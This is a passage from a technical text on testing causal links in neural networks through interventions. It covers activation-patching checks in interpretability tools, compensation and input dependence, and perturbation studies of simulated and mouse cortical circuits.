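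*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score text, flags patched activations with a distance above 2. It classifies a flagged patch as pernicious if its effect is at least 10 percent of the original difference in scores, and as harmless otherwise. The warning is useful, but the classification is too crude to show whether an effect is real, because patching a genuine driver should also have a large effect. The threshold is also too low for components with many dimensions. In a 100-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the typical distance is about 10, so the library would flag almost every ordinary activation.

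Another check compares the patch with the natural variation between inputs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions on Google's Gemma 3 kept the cosine similarity to the original activation above 0.99 and the ratio of lengths between 0.91 and 1.10. Between natural activations at the same positions, the middle 90 percent of values ranged from 0.997 to 1.000 for cosine similarity and from 0.90 to 1.11 for the length ratio. The paper concludes that its interventions stayed well within the natural range. The length ratios were within that range, but a cosine similarity just above 0.99 would fall slightly below it. Cosine similarity is also a weak test when all activations point in nearly the same direction, because unusual changes in the directions that normally vary little barely affect it.

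#### Compensation and dependence on the input

A later component may compensate for a change and hide a real link. Suppose unit i feeds j with weight 1, but also suppresses a unit k that feeds j as well:

k = ReLU(1 − i)
j = i + k.

When i is 1, k is 0 and j is 1. Switching i off turns k on, which keeps j at 1, so the link from i to j seems to have no effect. If the experimenter holds k at 0 while switching i off, j drops to 0, which reveals the link. Both results are correct, but the first measures i's total effect on j and the second measures its direct effect.

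Ameisen and colleagues use a similar procedure called constrained patching. Within the range of layers where they intervene, they hold MLP outputs at their original values apart from the intended change, and they keep attention patterns fixed throughout the model. Their predictions therefore don't include compensation by MLPs in that range or by changes in attention patterns. To learn what would happen in normal use, an experimenter has to let these components respond.

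Nonlinearity makes one unit's effect on another depend on the input. If j = ReLU(i + c − 2), raising i from 0 to 1 does nothing when c is 0 but raises j by 1 when c is 2. Finding no effect on a single prompt is therefore poor evidence that there is no link. The average effect over prompts can also be zero if i excites j on some inputs and inhibits it on others. The third step should cover many inputs and include the individual effects as well as their mean.

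### Perturbing a whole network

In *Responses to transient perturbation can distinguish intrinsic from latent criticality*, Crosser and Brinkman (2025) use a simulation to show that a brief disturbance can reveal whether a whole network generates its correlations or inherits them from hidden input.

Crosser and Brinkman simulated 15,625 spiking neurons in a three-dimensional grid, each connected to its nearest neighbours. Every neuron also received input from its own hidden unit in a second grid with the same wiring. They could tune either grid close to a critical point, a boundary between two kinds of collective behaviour, where fluctuations die away very slowly. Neuroscientists disagree about whether slow correlations in brain recordings mean that the recorded circuit is near such a point, or only that it receives slow signals, such as natural sounds.

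Covariances in ongoing activity decayed slowly if either the neurons or the hidden inputs were near their critical point, so they couldn't show which was. Crosser and Brinkman then raised or lowered every neuron's membrane potential by the same amount, let the network recover for 15 seconds, and averaged the activity of 25 neighbouring neurons over 400 trials. The response decayed slowly only if the neurons were near their critical point.

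The method works because the hidden input doesn't depend on the disturbance, so the input's effects average out over trials. In the earlier recurrent network with a feedback strength of 0.8, a disturbance along the main direction fades over several steps. In a network of unconnected units with a slow common input, activity also persists from step to step, but a disturbance to the units disappears immediately.

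Brain experiments would be harder than the simulation. A network near its critical point recovers slowly, so researchers may not have time for enough trials. The hidden inputs in the simulation also had the same regular wiring as the neurons, and Crosser and Brinkman acknowledge that real circuits are not wired this way. Artificial networks don't require averaging over trials, because an experimenter can run the same input with and without the disturbance, keeping any random numbers the same, and measure the difference exactly. But disturbing every unit at once shows only that the network sustains activity, not which units act on which.

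### Predicting interventions that a model has not seen

Interventions can also test a fitted model. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, begin with a case where no amount of passive recording would be enough. Two brain areas, A and B, are always either both active or both silent. In one circuit, outside input activates A with probability p₀, and A activates B. In the other, each area receives its own outside input with probability

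p₁ = 1 − √(1 − p₀),

and each activates the other. Both areas are active with probability p₀ in either circuit, so their activity is statistically identical. If p₀ is 0.5, switching off B leaves A active half the time in the first circuit but only 29 percent of the time in the second.

Sourmpis and colleagues then built two simulated circuits of 500 spiking neurons, one with connections only from area A to area B and the other with connections in both directions. Without interventions, the two circuits had almost the same activity. They fitted two types of recurrent network to 1,000 trials from each circuit. One type was standard, and the other had biological constraints, including a fixed sign for each neuron's outgoing connections and no inhibitory connections between areas. They tested the fitted networks on new trials and on interventions in B that were not used in the fitting.

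| Error in activity | Standard network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| One-way circuit, undisturbed | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| One-way circuit, disturbed | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| Two-way circuit, undisturbed | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Two-way circuit, disturbed | 1.22 | 0.28 |

The standard network fitted normal activity slightly better but predicted the effects of the interventions much worse. On average, its predicted change in how often area A became active was off by 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained network. Even the constrained network's error is too large to distinguish the two circuits by this measure, because switching off B changed how often A became active by only 3 points in the two-way circuit and not at all in the other.

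The pattern was weaker in real data. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted the same types of network to recordings of 1,500 neurons from six areas of the mouse cortex, then predicted how switching off each area would change the animals' licking in a touch-detection task. The standard network again fitted normal activity better, with an error of 0.62 against 0.76 for the constrained network, but its predictions of the change in licking were off by an average of 21 percentage points, against 16. In both the simulated and mouse data, most of the improvement came from the fixed signs and the ban on long-range inhibition. The interventions stimulated particular types of cell, so it helped to know in advance how each type affects its neighbours.

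An analyst of a trained network can run the same kind of test by fitting a model to normal activations and keeping some interventions for evaluation. Treated as a causal model, factor analysis predicts that changing one unit leaves all the others unchanged. For units in different layers or in a recurrent network, a single intervention can refute that prediction, however well the model fits the correlations.
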